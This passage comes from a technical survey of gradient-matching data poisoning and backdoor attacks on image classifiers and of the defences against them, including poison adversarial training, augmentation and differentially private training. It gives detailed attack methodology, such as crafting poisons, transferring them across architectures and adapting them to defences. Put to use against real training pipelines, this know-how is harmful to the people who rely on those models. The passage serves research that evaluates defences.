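For 500 poisons on CIFAR-10, 250 updates process 125,000 images, the same number as 2.5 epochs of normal training. All eight restarts process as many images as 20 epochs, though each image takes more computation than usual because of the second differentiation. Restarts take little enough computation here to replace additional surrogates, and Geiping and colleagues found that adding restarts improved success even with a single surrogate.

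The attacker doesn't need to know exactly which data the victim will use. In one ImageNet test, the victim discarded a random half of the training set, poisons included, and the attack still worked in all five runs. When the surrogate had also trained on only a random half, the success rate was 80%. With 70% of the data missing, it was 60% in both cases. These rates are rough estimates because each setting had only five runs.

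The attack is much harder with several targets. With a budget of 1%, the success rate fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36.25% for four. The poisons' combined gradient has to point towards several unrelated gradients, so it matches each one less closely. Raising the budget to 4% increased the success rate for four targets to 65%.

The single-target attack has also proved strong against undefended models in more recent tests. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* reports an average success rate of 78.94% across 900 combinations of CIFAR-10 aeroplane photographs and adversarial labels, again with 1% of the data poisoned.

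### When aligned gradients lower the adversarial loss

The worked example covers one step on one poison. Geiping and colleagues adapt a classical result from optimisation theory to show when the effect continues over a whole training run. Write $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ for the adversarial loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ for the victim's loss on its full training set, and $\gamma_k$ for the angle between their gradients at step $k$. Their Proposition 1, which they call adversarial descent, makes two assumptions:

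- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is bounded below, and its gradient changes by at most $K$ times the distance the weights move.
- The victim uses plain gradient descent, $\theta^{k+1}=\theta^k-\alpha_k\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta^k)$.

If the gradients are positively aligned and the step size satisfies

$$\alpha_k K \;\le\; \beta\,\cos\gamma_k\,\frac{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^k)\|}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta^k)\|}\qquad\text{for some fixed }\beta<1,$$

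then the adversarial loss falls at that step. If the alignment also stays above some fixed positive value from a certain step onwards, the gradient of the adversarial loss tends to zero. (The proposition as printed has the ratio of norms upside down. The published proof uses the form given here.)

The proof starts from a standard bound on how far a smooth function can rise above its linear approximation. Applied to one step of the victim's training, it gives

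$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^{k+1})\le\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^k)-\alpha_k\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\|\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\|\cos\gamma_k+\tfrac{K}{2}\alpha_k^2\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\|^2.$$

The middle term is the decrease due to alignment, and the last term bounds how much curvature can offset that decrease. The condition on the step size keeps the offset smaller than the decrease, so the adversarial loss must fall. Since that loss is bounded below, the decreases over all steps have a finite sum. Suppose that each step is also at least a fixed fraction of the largest step the condition allows. Each decrease is then at least a constant times $\cos^2\gamma_k\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\|^2$. With the alignment bounded away from zero, the sum can be finite only if $\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\|$ tends to zero.

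The proposition omits this lower limit on the step size, but the conclusion does not follow without it. The victim's steps could otherwise shrink so quickly that training stops before the adversarial loss gets close to a minimum.

The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. In the worked example, $K$ is 1.25, so the condition allows steps up to about 0.185, but the adversarial loss fell even with a step more than five times as long. The result also does not guarantee that the attack succeeds. A vanishing gradient means only that the adversarial loss has levelled off, possibly at a value too high to change the label. The proposition also does not cover small random batches, momentum or weight decay, which are used to train real victim models.

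### Alignment at one point, training along a path

The larger difficulty is that the proposition requires alignment at nearly every step of training, while the attack optimises it at one fixed set of weights. The victim model starts from different random weights and may never come near those used in the attack. Geiping and colleagues acknowledge that this alignment requirement is the strongest assumption in their analysis.

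In the linear example, the gradient of any example points along the input whatever the weights are, so an alignment of 0.26 at $\theta=(0,0)$ is the same at all weights. In a deep network, alignment can change during training because an example's gradient depends on the activations in every layer and on the error signal that flows back through later layers, both of which change as the network trains. Alignment is certain to persist only if the attacker may change pixels without limit and turns a poison into a copy of the target.

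The proposition also concerns the gradient of the whole training set, whereas $\mathcal{B}$ measures only the poisons. Suppose the victim in the worked example also trains on a clean example $(0,1)$ with label −1, which lies in nearly the same direction as the target. A step on the average of the two gradients raises the adversarial loss from 0.693 to 0.758, even though the poison is as well aligned as before. With a second copy of the poison in the training set, the same step lowers the loss to 0.613. Success therefore depends on how strongly the clean data's gradient opposes that of the adversarial loss, as well as on the alignment of the poisons.

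To test whether alignment carries over to a real training run, Geiping and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on poisoned data and another on clean data. They recorded the alignment between the adversarial gradient and each batch's gradient, averaged over each epoch. Early in training, the alignment was positive for both models. It then stayed positive for the poisoned model but turned negative for the clean one, so training on clean data pushed the target away from the adversarial label.

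They stress the sign of these averages and give their size little weight, because many batches contain one poison or none. With 1% of the data poisoned and 128 images per batch, about 28% of batches contain none. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), a study of defences, says the alignment remains large during training, a stronger claim than Geiping and colleagues make.

*Sleeper Agent* (2021), which adapts gradient matching to backdoor attacks, gives a more direct measurement because it tracks the gradient of the poisons alone. On CIFAR-10, it compares a basic attack that succeeded 33.95% of the time with an improved one that succeeded 85.27% of the time. The improved attack kept far better alignment while the victim trained, as one would expect if lasting alignment makes these attacks work. But it also chose its poison images more carefully and retrained the surrogate along the way,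 so the comparison can't isolate alignment as the cause.

A visualisation in the 2021 study by Geiping and colleagues shows that, in an undefended network, the poisons cluster on the opposite side of feature space from the target, rather than around it as in a feature collision. The decision boundary moves until the target falls within the adversarial class.

The attacker can improve the odds by choosing the surrogate well. At an attack radius of 16, a surrogate trained for only 20 epochs could be enough, while at a radius of 8 more training gave better results. The attacker can also account for uncertainty about retraining in the objective. *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (2023) identifies the many possible outcomes of retraining as a major obstacle to poisoning. At each update, its method searches near the surrogate's weights for the model on which the poisons work worst, and optimises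 the poisons for that model. This search is local and keeps the surrogate's architecture, so it covers only some of the ways a victim can differ from the surrogate.

### Augmentation and other architectures

Data augmentation shows how a small difference between the attacker's calculation and the victim's training can ruin the attack. Most victims randomly shift, crop and flip each image before every training step, so they never compute the gradient of the exact image that the attacker prepared. Geiping and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a radius of 16 and a 1% budget:

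| Surrogates | Attacker augments the poisons while optimising | Victim augments during training | Poison success (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | 100% (0.0) |
| 1 | No | Yes | 32.5% (12.3) |
| 8 | No | No, as printed | 78.75% (11.8) |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 91.25% (6.1) |

Ordinary data augmentation, though not intended as a defence here, cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%. The attacker regained most of that drop by applying the same kind of random transformations at every update and differentiating through them. Poisons made this way have to produce a useful gradient after many different shifts and crops.

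The published table lists "No" for victim augmentation in the eight-surrogate entry, but this is probably a misprint. If the victim did no augmentation, adding seven surrogates would have lowered the attack's success from 100% to 78.75%. Geiping and colleagues also present the result as evidence that augmenting the poisons can replace a large ensemble, which makes sense only if the victim did augment. In that case, eight surrogates raised success from 32.5% to 78.75%, while augmenting the poisons raised it to 91.25% without training seven more networks.

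Differences in architecture call for a different remedy. The next results come from 100 fixed trials at a radius of 8 with a 1% budget. In the first two rows the attacker used only ResNet-18 surrogates, and in the last row two networks of each type:

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% | 29.67% |
| 4 ResNet-18 | 55% | 37% | 7% | 33.00% |
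| 2 ResNet-18, 2 MobileNet-V2, 2 VGG11 | 49% | 38% | 35% | 40.67% |

Poisons made on a ResNet-18 transferred fairly well to MobileNet-V2, which is similar in design, but hardly at all to VGG11. Adding three more ResNets as surrogates made no difference to the success rate on VGG11. The mixed ensemble, which included a network of VGG11's kind, raised that rate from 8% to 35% and reduced success on the other two victims only slightly.

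*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It approximates the victim's loss as a linear function of the change to a poisoned example. Under this approximation, a change of a given size does the most damage when it points along the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to that example. An attack that follows a surrogate's gradient is therefore less effective the more the two gradients differ in direction.

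The attack is weaker when the architecture is completely unknown, but it can still succeed. Geiping and colleagues used a ResNet-18 to make poisons for ImageNet, altering 0.1% of the images by up to 32 per pixel. They then uploaded the dataset to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains an image classifier without revealing its design. In all five training runs, the adversarial label was among the model's top five predictions for the target. It ranked first in one run, which is a 20% success rate under the strict definition of poison success.

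### What changes when the victim trains with a defence

A training-time defence can disrupt gradient matching in two ways. First, the attacker may compute gradients at the wrong weights. A defended model learns different features from an ordinary one, so gradients that align at an ordinary surrogate's weights may not align at any point on the defended training path. Second, the defence can change the loss, the inputs or the gradient before each update, and the attacker has to match the gradient that the defender's updates follow after those changes.

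Augmentation alters the inputs mildly, while differentially private training alters the gradient directly. To limit the influence of any single example, the defender clips the gradient to a maximum length and adds random noise. As with augmentation, the attacker can imitate the defense. Geiping and colleagues applied the same clipping to the poisons' gradient and added fresh noise each time they evaluated $\mathcal{B}$. They found this naive imitation a good baseline counter-attack.

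Evasion adversarial training changes the weights and the gradient together. Because the victim trains on shifted copies of the poisons, the condition the attacker needs is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big)\;\approx\;\frac1P\sum_{i=1}^P\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i+\delta_i(\theta),\theta),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\delta_i(\theta)$ is the defender's worst-case shift, and $\theta$ now has to resemble the weights of an adversarially trained network. Zhang and colleagues measured how much an attacker loses by ignoring this. With 4% of CIFAR-10 poisoned at a radius of 16, the original attack succeeded 95% of the time against ordinary training. Against adversarial training with a defence radius of only 2, the same kind of attack never succeeded on the same architecture.

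The attacker can't correct the inputs without also having suitable weights, because the defender's shift depends on the weights. Suppose the defender may also move each coordinate of the poison $(2.5,-0.5)$ from the worked example by 0.5. If both of the model's weights are positive, the shift that raises the loss most is $(-0.5,-0.5)$, which returns the poison to $(2,-1)$ and the alignment to zero. If the weights are $(1,-1)$, the shift that raises the loss most is instead $(-0.5,+0.5)$, which moves the poison to $(2,0)$ and raises the alignment to 0.45.

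An attacker can train a defended surrogate and still match the wrong gradient by computing it on the published poisons instead of the shifted copies that the defense trains on. An attacker can also simulate the shifts correctly but on an ordinary surrogate, where they point in directions that the defended model would never produce. To interpret a failed adaptive attack, a reader needs to know how the surrogate was trained, exactly which loss the attacker differentiated, and on which inputs.

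## Retraining the surrogate under the defender's own procedure

An attacker can get weights like those of a defended victim by running the defender's training procedure on clean data. The attacker then uses the resulting network, a defended surrogate, in place of an ordinary surrogate. In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) defended classifiers by training them on blends of four images. Gradient matching succeeded in 5% of trials with an ordinary surrogate and in 55% with a defended one. The designers of another defence, poison adversarial training, report that gradient matching failed every time against it, even with a defended surrogate.

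### How poison adversarial training works

In evasion adversarial training, the perturbed image is also the one the model might get wrong, whereas a poison affects the prediction for a different image. Geiping and colleagues start from a game in which both sides change the same training images. The attacker adds $\Delta$, the defender adds $\delta$, and the victim trains on the result:

$$\min_{\Delta}\;\max_{\delta}\;\mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta(\Delta+\delta)),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big).$$

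A defender who knew the poisons could choose $\delta=-\Delta$ and restore the clean images. A real defender knows neither the poisons nor the target, so Geiping and colleagues average over stand-in targets from the training data:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x^t,\,y^{\text{adv}})}\Big[\min_{\Delta}\;\mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta(\Delta+\delta)),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big)\Big].$$

The problem inside the brackets is the attacker's bilevel problem, so the defender can also use any method that attackers use to approximate it, such as unrolling or gradient matching.

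The algorithm never actually computes $\delta$. Lowering the loss on a stand-in target's correct label has much the same effect as raising it on the adversarial label, so the defender leaves the simulated poisons in place and adjusts the weights. An earlier workshop paper by Geiping and colleagues gives an objective that is closer to what the code does. With gradient matching as the simulated attack, it reads

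$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_p+\Delta_p,\theta),y_p\big)+\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_t,\theta),y_t\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta_p\in\arg\min_{\Delta}\;\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta).$$

Here $x_p$ is an image that the defender poisons, $x_t$ is a stand-in target, and $y_p$ and $y_t$ are their correct labels. $\mathcal{B}$ is one minus the alignment, as before, and $\Delta$ stays within a radius the defender chooses. Evasion adversarial training is a special case of this framework in which the simulated attack raises the training loss directly.

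For each batch of 128 images, the defender does the following:

1. **Split the batch.** Each image joins the poison group with probability $s$ and otherwise becomes a stand-in target. At $s=0.75$, this gives 96 poisons and 32 targets on average.
2. **Choose a malicious label.** All the stand-in targets receive the label that occurs most often in the poison group.
3. **Run a short attack.** The defender perturbs the poison group for five steps, using the current model's gradients, so that training on it would teach the model the malicious label for the targets.
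4. **Update the model.** The defender recombines the two groups, gives every image its correct label and takes an ordinary training step.

Random malicious labels would produce target gradients that point in many directions and largely cancel when averaged. Using the most common label avoids this and imitates the real attack, in which all the poisons come from the adversarial class. The imitation is loose because the defender perturbs all 96 poisons, but with ten classes, typically only about 14 or 15 of them have the most common label.

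The defender's simulated attack takes five steps, far fewer than the 240 the real attacker uses in these experiments. Geiping and colleagues chose five to save time, and point out that the defender has the advantage of attacking the exact model in its current state. The simulated attacker also controls three quarters of the batch, while the real one controls about 1% of the dataset. But the simulated attacker has to mislead the model on 32 unrelated targets at once.

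### Matching gradients on a defended surrogate

Geiping and colleagues found that the best way to attack this defence is to retrain the surrogate with the same defence and hyperparameters (settings such as $s$ and the learning rate) that the defender uses. The attacker then runs ordinary gradient matching on this surrogate. A feature-collision attack instead uses the target's features from the retrained network.

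The final layer shows why this improves the estimate. Let $p^t$ and $p_i$ be the probabilities that the network assigns to each class for the target and for the $i$-th poison. Let $e$ be the vector with a 1 for the adversarial label and 0 elsewhere, and let $\phi$ be the features that enter the final layer. The inner product of the target's gradient and the poison's gradient, taken over that layer's weights $W$, is

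$$\big\langle\nabla_W\mathcal{L}^t,\;\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_i\big\rangle=\big\langle p^t-e,\;p_i-e\big\rangle\,\big\langle\phi(x^t),\;\phi(x_i+\Delta_i)\big\rangle.$$

Both factors depend on how the network was trained. The first depends on the network's predictions, which are generally less confident in defended networks. The second measures how similar the two images' features are, and Geiping and colleagues found that their defence changes a network's features substantially.

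A model's confidence in each poison's label determines how much that poison contributes to the summed gradient, whose direction the attacker optimises. Suppose an ordinary surrogate gives the correct label a probability of 99.9% for one dog poison and 99% for another. The second poison's error is ten times as large, so it tends to dominate the sum. If a defended network assigns 85% and 80% to the same images, they contribute almost equally. The summed gradient may therefore point in the direction the attacker wants on the ordinary surrogate but not on the defended victim.

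The defended surrogate still differs from a victim trained from scratch in its initial weights and batch order. In the fine-tuning and last-layer experiments, the attacker has the exact defended network that the victim starts from.

### Running the defence inside the attack

Retraining gives the attacker better weights, but the attacker could also imitate what the defender does to the poisons in each batch. Geiping and colleagues tried this by applying the defence's batch procedure while optimising the poisons, as one more random change to the input. This weakened the attack. They attribute the result to gradient masking, arguing that the extra perturbations made the poisons too difficult to optimise. They compare it to test-time attacks, where adding perturbations while constructing an adversarial example is also counterproductive.

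They give no success rates for this version and no measurements that would distinguish gradient masking from other causes, but their explanation is plausible. Unlike a random crop, the defender's short attack depends on what the attacker has done to the image, and it can overwrite the attacker's changes while pursuing a different stand-in target each time.

In the two-weight example from the previous section, the attacker's poison $(2.5,-0.5)$ has an alignment of 0.26 with the real target. Suppose the defender may move each coordinate by 0.5 and the malicious label is +1. For the stand-in target $(1,-1)$, the defender's best move turns the poison into $(2,-1)$, and its alignment with the real target falls to zero. For the stand-in target $(-1,1)$, the best move sets the second coordinate to zero, and the alignment rises to 0.45. The weights are the same in both cases, so the difference comes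 entirely from the random choice of stand-in.

A common remedy for this kind of randomness is to average the gradient over many random draws before each update. Geiping and colleagues do not report trying it. If gradient masking caused this version to fail, the failure is not evidence that the defence works.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Geiping and colleagues tested the defence on an 18-layer ResNet with $s=0.75$ and, except where noted below, a radius of 16. Most of the results come from 20 trials. The table gives poison success, with standard errors in brackets where the trials had different outcomes:

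| Attack | What the victim retrains | No defence | Defence simulates the same attack | Defence simulates gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Everything, from scratch | 90% (6.71) | 0% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | Everything, from scratch | 69.5% (9.34) | 10% (9.49) | 10% (9.49) |
| Bullseye Polytope | Everything, by fine-tuning | 80% (8.94) | 0% | 8.33% (7.98) |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer | 100% | 10% (6.71) | 0% |
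| Poison Frogs | Last layer | 100% | 15% (7.98) | 0% |
| Gradient matching, Euclidean distance | Last layer | 95% (4.87) | 0% | 5% (4.87) |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer | 55.59% (5.65) | 24.78% (6.82) | 3.32% (0.79) |

In the published table, the headings of the last two columns, "Same Attack" and "Strongest Attack", refer to the attack that the defender simulates during training. They are easy to misread as the attack that the victim faces, which is named at the start of each row. For example, the 8.33% for Bullseye Polytope is its success rate against a model trained on simulated gradient matching.

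Training against gradient matching therefore also protected the model against several other attacks. The improvement is clearest for the hidden-trigger backdoor, in which the attacker perturbs training images until their features resemble those of images carrying the trigger. Most of the other differences between the last two columns are one to three trials.

The defence did worst against Convex Polytope, an older attack that surrounds the target with poisons in feature space, reducing its success rate from 90% to 40%. Geiping and colleagues considered this attack brittle and tested it in a setting where it works, with features learned on a different dataset, CIFAR-100, and the last layer trained for only ten epochs. The published standard errors (10 and 16.32 percentage points) are consistent with ten trials, so the 40% probably represents four successes.

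Protection also transferred less well when the attacker stamped a visible four-by-four-pixel patch on 5% of the training images. Training with random noise patches reduced the success of a noisy checkerboard trigger from 69.89% to 29.77%, but success with a Firefox logo fell only from 79.68% to 66.06%. Patches cut from other training images reduced success to about 26% for both triggers. Optimising the patches by gradient matching took over six hours and hardly helped.

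To see how the defence works, Geiping and colleagues plotted the network's features. In a defended network, poisons made to collide with the target no longer gathered around it. The network gave any that did come close the target's correct label, even though it had been trained on them with a different one. In effect, it treated these poisons as mislabelled images of the target's class.

This protection came at a moderate cost in accuracy, which fell from 92.01% to 88.32% for the network trained from scratch. The split probability $s$ controls the trade-off. These figures are for Bullseye Polytope when the victim retrains only the last layer:

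| Split probability $s$ | Poison success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 91.97% |
| 0.25 | 90% | 91.24% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 89.83% |
| 0.75 | 10% | 88.64% |

Most of the benefit came between $s = 0.5$ and $s = 0.75$, where accuracy fell by only 1.2 percentage points. One likely reason is that the simulated attack is weak when $s$ is low. At $s = 0.25$, about 32 poisons have to mislead the model on 96 targets. At $s = 0.75$, there are about 96 poisons for 32 targets, so the model trains against a much stronger attack.

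Evasion adversarial training with a defence radius of 8 reduced the attack's success rate to 5% in the same test, but accuracy fell to 77.80%. Two methods of filtering out suspicious images stopped the attack completely and kept accuracy above 91%. However, the setting favoured the filters, because poisons that collide with the target are easy to detect and the researchers had set the expected number of poisons for both filters in advance.

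### The same recipe against other defences

Geiping and colleagues describe some forms of data augmentation as special cases of poison adversarial training. If the simulated attacker faintly superimposes the target on the poisons, the procedure becomes mixup, which averages training images and their labels. Cutout, which blanks out a random patch of an image, corresponds to training against a plain grey patch. CutMix, which pastes a patch from one image onto another and mixes the labels in proportion to area, is the same as training against patches from other training images.

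Borgnia and colleagues had already tested such augmentations as defences against gradient matching, again with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a radius of 16 and a 1% budget. They adapted the attack by training the surrogate with the victim's augmentation. For differentially private training, they instead changed the gradient that the attacker matches.

| Defence | Success, original attack | Success, adapted attack | Accuracy |
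|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81.25% | 91.64% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |
| Differentially private training, noise 0.01 | 77% | 86% | 91.33% |
| Differentially private training, noise 0.05 | 1% | 40% | 81.62% |

MaxUp creates several random versions of each image, in this case four with different patches blanked out, and trains on the one with the highest loss. It looked exactly as strong as mixing four images when the attack used an ordinary surrogate, but the adapted attack showed a large difference between the two defenses.

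Adapting to CutMix appeared to make the attack worse, lowering its success rate from 75% to 60%. Borgnia and colleagues note that the attacker cannot know in advance where the patch will fall, whereas mixup leaves the whole perturbation visible in the blended image. This would explain why adapting does not help much, but not why it would do harm. With 20 runs per setting, the decrease is from 15 successes to 12, which may be chance. An attacker can use whichever version works better, so CutMix should be judged on the 75% success rate of the non-adaptive attack.

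The number of runs behind some of these figures is uncertain. Borgnia and colleagues state that they averaged over 20 runs with one target each, which can only produce multiples of 5%. The 81.25% for cutout is not a multiple of 5%, but would fit 13 successes in 16 runs. The extended study, *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021), gives an adapted result of 72.73% for two-image mixup, which would fit 8 successes in 11 runs.

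*DP-InstaHide* also compares defences in a way that probably favours mixup. One table lists poison success as 86.25% for differentially private training and 5% for four-image mixup. The first figure matches the adapted attack's result in the earlier study, while the second comes from the original attack. If both attacks were adapted, the figures would be about 86% and 55%.

The attack on differentially private training follows *Witches' Brew*, in which the attacker applies the defender's clipping and noise to the poisons' gradient. Geiping and colleagues assumed there that the attacker knows the noise level. They also clipped the gradient of each batch as a whole. Standard differentially private training clips each example's gradient instead, so their results don't show how the attack would fare against it.

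The reason this adaptation helps is geometric. Random noise in a space with millions of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction. If $g$ is the poisons' gradient after clipping, $\eta$ is the noise and $\gamma$ is the angle between $g$ and the target's gradient, the alignment that the attacker computes is approximately

$$\cos\gamma\;\frac{\|g\|}{\sqrt{\|g\|^2+\|\eta\|^2}}.$$

Without noise, the fraction is 1 and only the angle affects the alignment. With noise, a longer gradient also improves the alignment, up to the clipping limit, so the attacker has a reason to make poisons whose influence survives the noise. This attack corrects the gradient, while the attack on CutMix corrects the surrogate's weights.

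### How demanding the adaptive tests were

The results on augmentation are indirect evidence in favour of poison adversarial training. They show that retraining the surrogate can recover much of an attack's success, so gradient matching didn't fail against this defence merely because retraining never helps. In a nearly identical set-up, poison adversarial training also had lower poison success and higher accuracy than either four-image mixup or MaxUp. But Geiping and colleagues claim more generally that their defence withstands adaptive attacks, and some of their tests were less demanding than that claim suggests.

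Geiping and colleagues did not adapt MetaPoison to the defence. They downloaded ten poisoned datasets that its creators had published, each aimed at a different bird photograph. The poisons had been optimised against undefended surrogates, with a radius of 8 and slight colour changes. One of the ten datasets succeeded against the defended model, so the 10% success rate is for an unadapted attack. Accuracy also fell further in this test than in the others, from 86.11% to 78.40% when the defence simulated gradient matching.

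The gradient-matching attack used only one defended surrogate and optimised the poisons from a single random start, instead of the eight starts used in *Witches' Brew*. Geiping and colleagues explain that restarts seem to bring only a minor benefit and that computation was limited. However, restarts can add little to an attack that already succeeds 90% of the time on undefended models, and they might matter more when the poisons are harder to optimise. Seven more restarts would have added about 35 minutes to a trial that took roughly eight hours, mostly spent training the two defended networks.

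The attack also matched a gradient that the victim follows only some of the time. When a victim trains with this defence, each of the attacker's poisons falls into the poison group with probability $s$, and the defender perturbs it again. Otherwise it serves as a stand-in target, and the victim trains on it without that extra perturbation. Leaving aside the usual crops and flips, the average gradient from the $i$-th poison at weights $\theta$ is

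$$s\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\Big[\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i+\delta_i,\theta),y_i\big)\Big]+(1-s)\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i\big),$$

where $\delta_i$ is the defender's perturbation in a particular batch. Over 40 epochs at $s=0.75$, the victim sees each poison about 30 times with this perturbation and 10 times without it. The retrained surrogate supplies suitable weights $\theta$, but the attacker matches only the gradient in the second term. Running the defence inside the attack was an attempt to account for the first. An attacker could instead compute $\delta_i$ for many random batches on the defended surrogate, treat these perturbations as fixed, and match the average of the whole expression. Geiping and colleagues report no such test.

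One of their other experiments avoids this mismatch. They trained a network with the defence, froze it, and let the victim train a new last layer normally on data poisoned with Bullseye Polytope. The attacker knew the frozen features exactly, and the victim added no perturbations the attacker had not anticipated. Poison success was 20%, compared with 100% for an undefended network and 10% when the victim also used the defence for the last layer. The drop from 100% to 20% is good evidence that the defence makes the features themselves harder to exploit. It is weaker evidence about training from scratch, where the attacker must also predict the features.

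The 0% success rate for gradient matching from scratch also comes from only 20 trials, too few to rule out a true rate of 10%, and it applies to a 1% poison budget. Geiping and colleagues also tested budgets up to 10%, where every image in the adversarial class was a poison. The defence still reduced the attack's success rate, but that rate rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the budget.

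The defence's designers produced all of these results themselves. Zhang and colleagues later designed an attack that changes both the surrogate's weights and the gradient to be matched, but it targets evasion adversarial training.

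## Matching gradients against evasion adversarial training

A victim who uses evasion adversarial training shifts the published images by up to the defence radius ε0 and trains on the shifted copies. To attack this defence, Zhang and colleagues train a surrogate in the same way and try to match the gradient that the shifted copies produce. Against a weak setting of the defence, their attack succeeded in 62.5% of trials on CIFAR-10, while ordinary gradient matching never succeeded. To save computation, they replaced their original objective with a simpler one that omits the shifted copies, but their justification for doing so has gaps.

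### The exact objective

The attack compares two gradients at the weights $\theta_d$ of a defended surrogate. One comes from the target with its adversarial label, and the other from a poison image $x$ with its correct label $y$:

$$g^t=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta_d),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big),\qquad g(x)=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(x,\theta_d),\,y\big).$$

Zhang and colleagues print their matching loss as the cosine of the angle between the gradients. Minimising the cosine would make the gradients point in opposite directions, so they presumably mean one minus the cosine, as in *Witches' Brew*. With $D(u,v)$ for this distance between two gradients $u$ and $v$, the attacker would like to solve, for each poison,

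$$\min_{\|\Delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D\big(g(x+\Delta+\delta^*),\,g^t\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \delta^*\in\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_0}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x+\Delta+\delta,\theta_d),\,y\big).$$

The right-hand part imitates the defender, who looks for the shift $\delta^*$ that most raises the loss. The left-hand part chooses the attacker's change $\Delta$ so that the gradient still points towards the adversarial label after that shift. This is again a bilevel problem, because $\delta^*$ depends on $\Delta$. But the inner problem now optimizes the pixels of one image with the weights fixed, rather than requiring a whole training run.

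As written, the objective is computed separately for each poison, and the attacker minimises its average over all poisons. *Witches' Brew* instead sums the poisons' gradients before comparing the total with the target's, so one poison can compensate for another's error.

### The cheaper objective

Zhang and colleagues consider the exact objective too inefficient to solve directly, and simplify it in two steps. They first split it in two, using the unshifted poison as an intermediate point:

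$$D\big(g(x+\Delta+\delta^*),\,g^t\big)\;\le\; D\big(g(x+\Delta+\delta^*),\,g(x+\Delta)\big)+D\big(g(x+\Delta),\,g^t\big).$$

The last term is ordinary gradient matching on a defended surrogate. The term before it measures how much the defender's shift changes the direction of the poison's gradient, so computing it still requires $\delta^*$.

The second step replaces that term with a reward for high loss. If a poison already has the highest loss of any image within ε0 of it, the defender gains nothing by moving it, and the shift disappears. The attacker therefore tries to push the loss up while matching gradients:

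$$\min_{\|\Delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\Big\{-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(x+\Delta,\theta_d),\,y\big)+D\big(g(x+\Delta),\,g^t\big)\Big\}.$$

The weight λ controls how much the loss counts. Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.01 for CIFAR-10 and 0.001 for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Their reported experiments use only this objective, which takes less computation. It reflects the defence through the surrogate's weights, but it computes the poisons' gradient on the published images, which the victim always shifts further before training.

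### Testing the simplification

The first step uses the triangle inequality, which requires that the distance between two points never exceed the sum of their distances to a third. Cosine distance doesn't satisfy it, as *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) points out. For three vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the cosine distance from the first to the last is 1, but the distances from each vector to the next add up to only $2\times(1-0.707)\approx0.59$.

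The first step is easy to repair. For vectors $u$ and $v$ of length one, *Dynamic User-Defined Similarity Searching in Semi-Structured Text Retrieval* (2007) notes that

$$\|u-v\|^2=2-2\langle u,v\rangle=2D(u,v),$$

so the square root of the cosine distance does satisfy the triangle inequality. Squaring gives a weaker bound for the cosine distance itself:

$$D(u,w)\;\le\;\Big(\sqrt{D(u,v)}+\sqrt{D(v,w)}\Big)^2\;\le\;2D(u,v)+2D(v,w).$$

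In the example, the right-hand side is now 1.17, which is above 1 as required. Doubling the sum does not change which poisons minimise it, so an attacker who minimised the two-part objective would still lower an upper bound on the exact objective, though the bound may be loose.

The second step cannot be repaired in this way, because a poison with a high loss is not necessarily at a maximum of the loss. It can still sit on a steep slope, where the defender can raise the loss further by moving it. In the two-weight model, for example, suppose that both weights are positive and the defence radius is 0.25, so the defender subtracts 0.25 from each coordinate of a poison labelled +1. This shift barely turns the gradient of the poison $(2.5,-0.5)$, with a cosine distance of 0.008 between the gradients before and after it. The poison with the highest loss of all those the attacker may use is $(1.5,-1.5)$.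 The same shift turns its gradient more, with a cosine distance of 0.014, and even before the shift its alignment with the target is −0.32, compared with 0.26 for the first poison. With enough weight on the loss term, the objective that takes less computation would choose $(1.5,-1.5)$, although it is worse in both respects.

A linear model is an unfavourable case because its loss has no maximum where a poison could settle. In a deep network, the loss term may sometimes work as Zhang and colleagues intend. It may also help by increasing the magnitude of the poisons' gradients, which Chen and colleagues argued can be too small to influence training much. Zhang and colleagues report no measurements of the defender's shift or the gradients' magnitude that would show which effect matters. With λ at 0.01 or less, the term may also have had little influence, though that depends on how much each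 part of the objective changes with the pixels.

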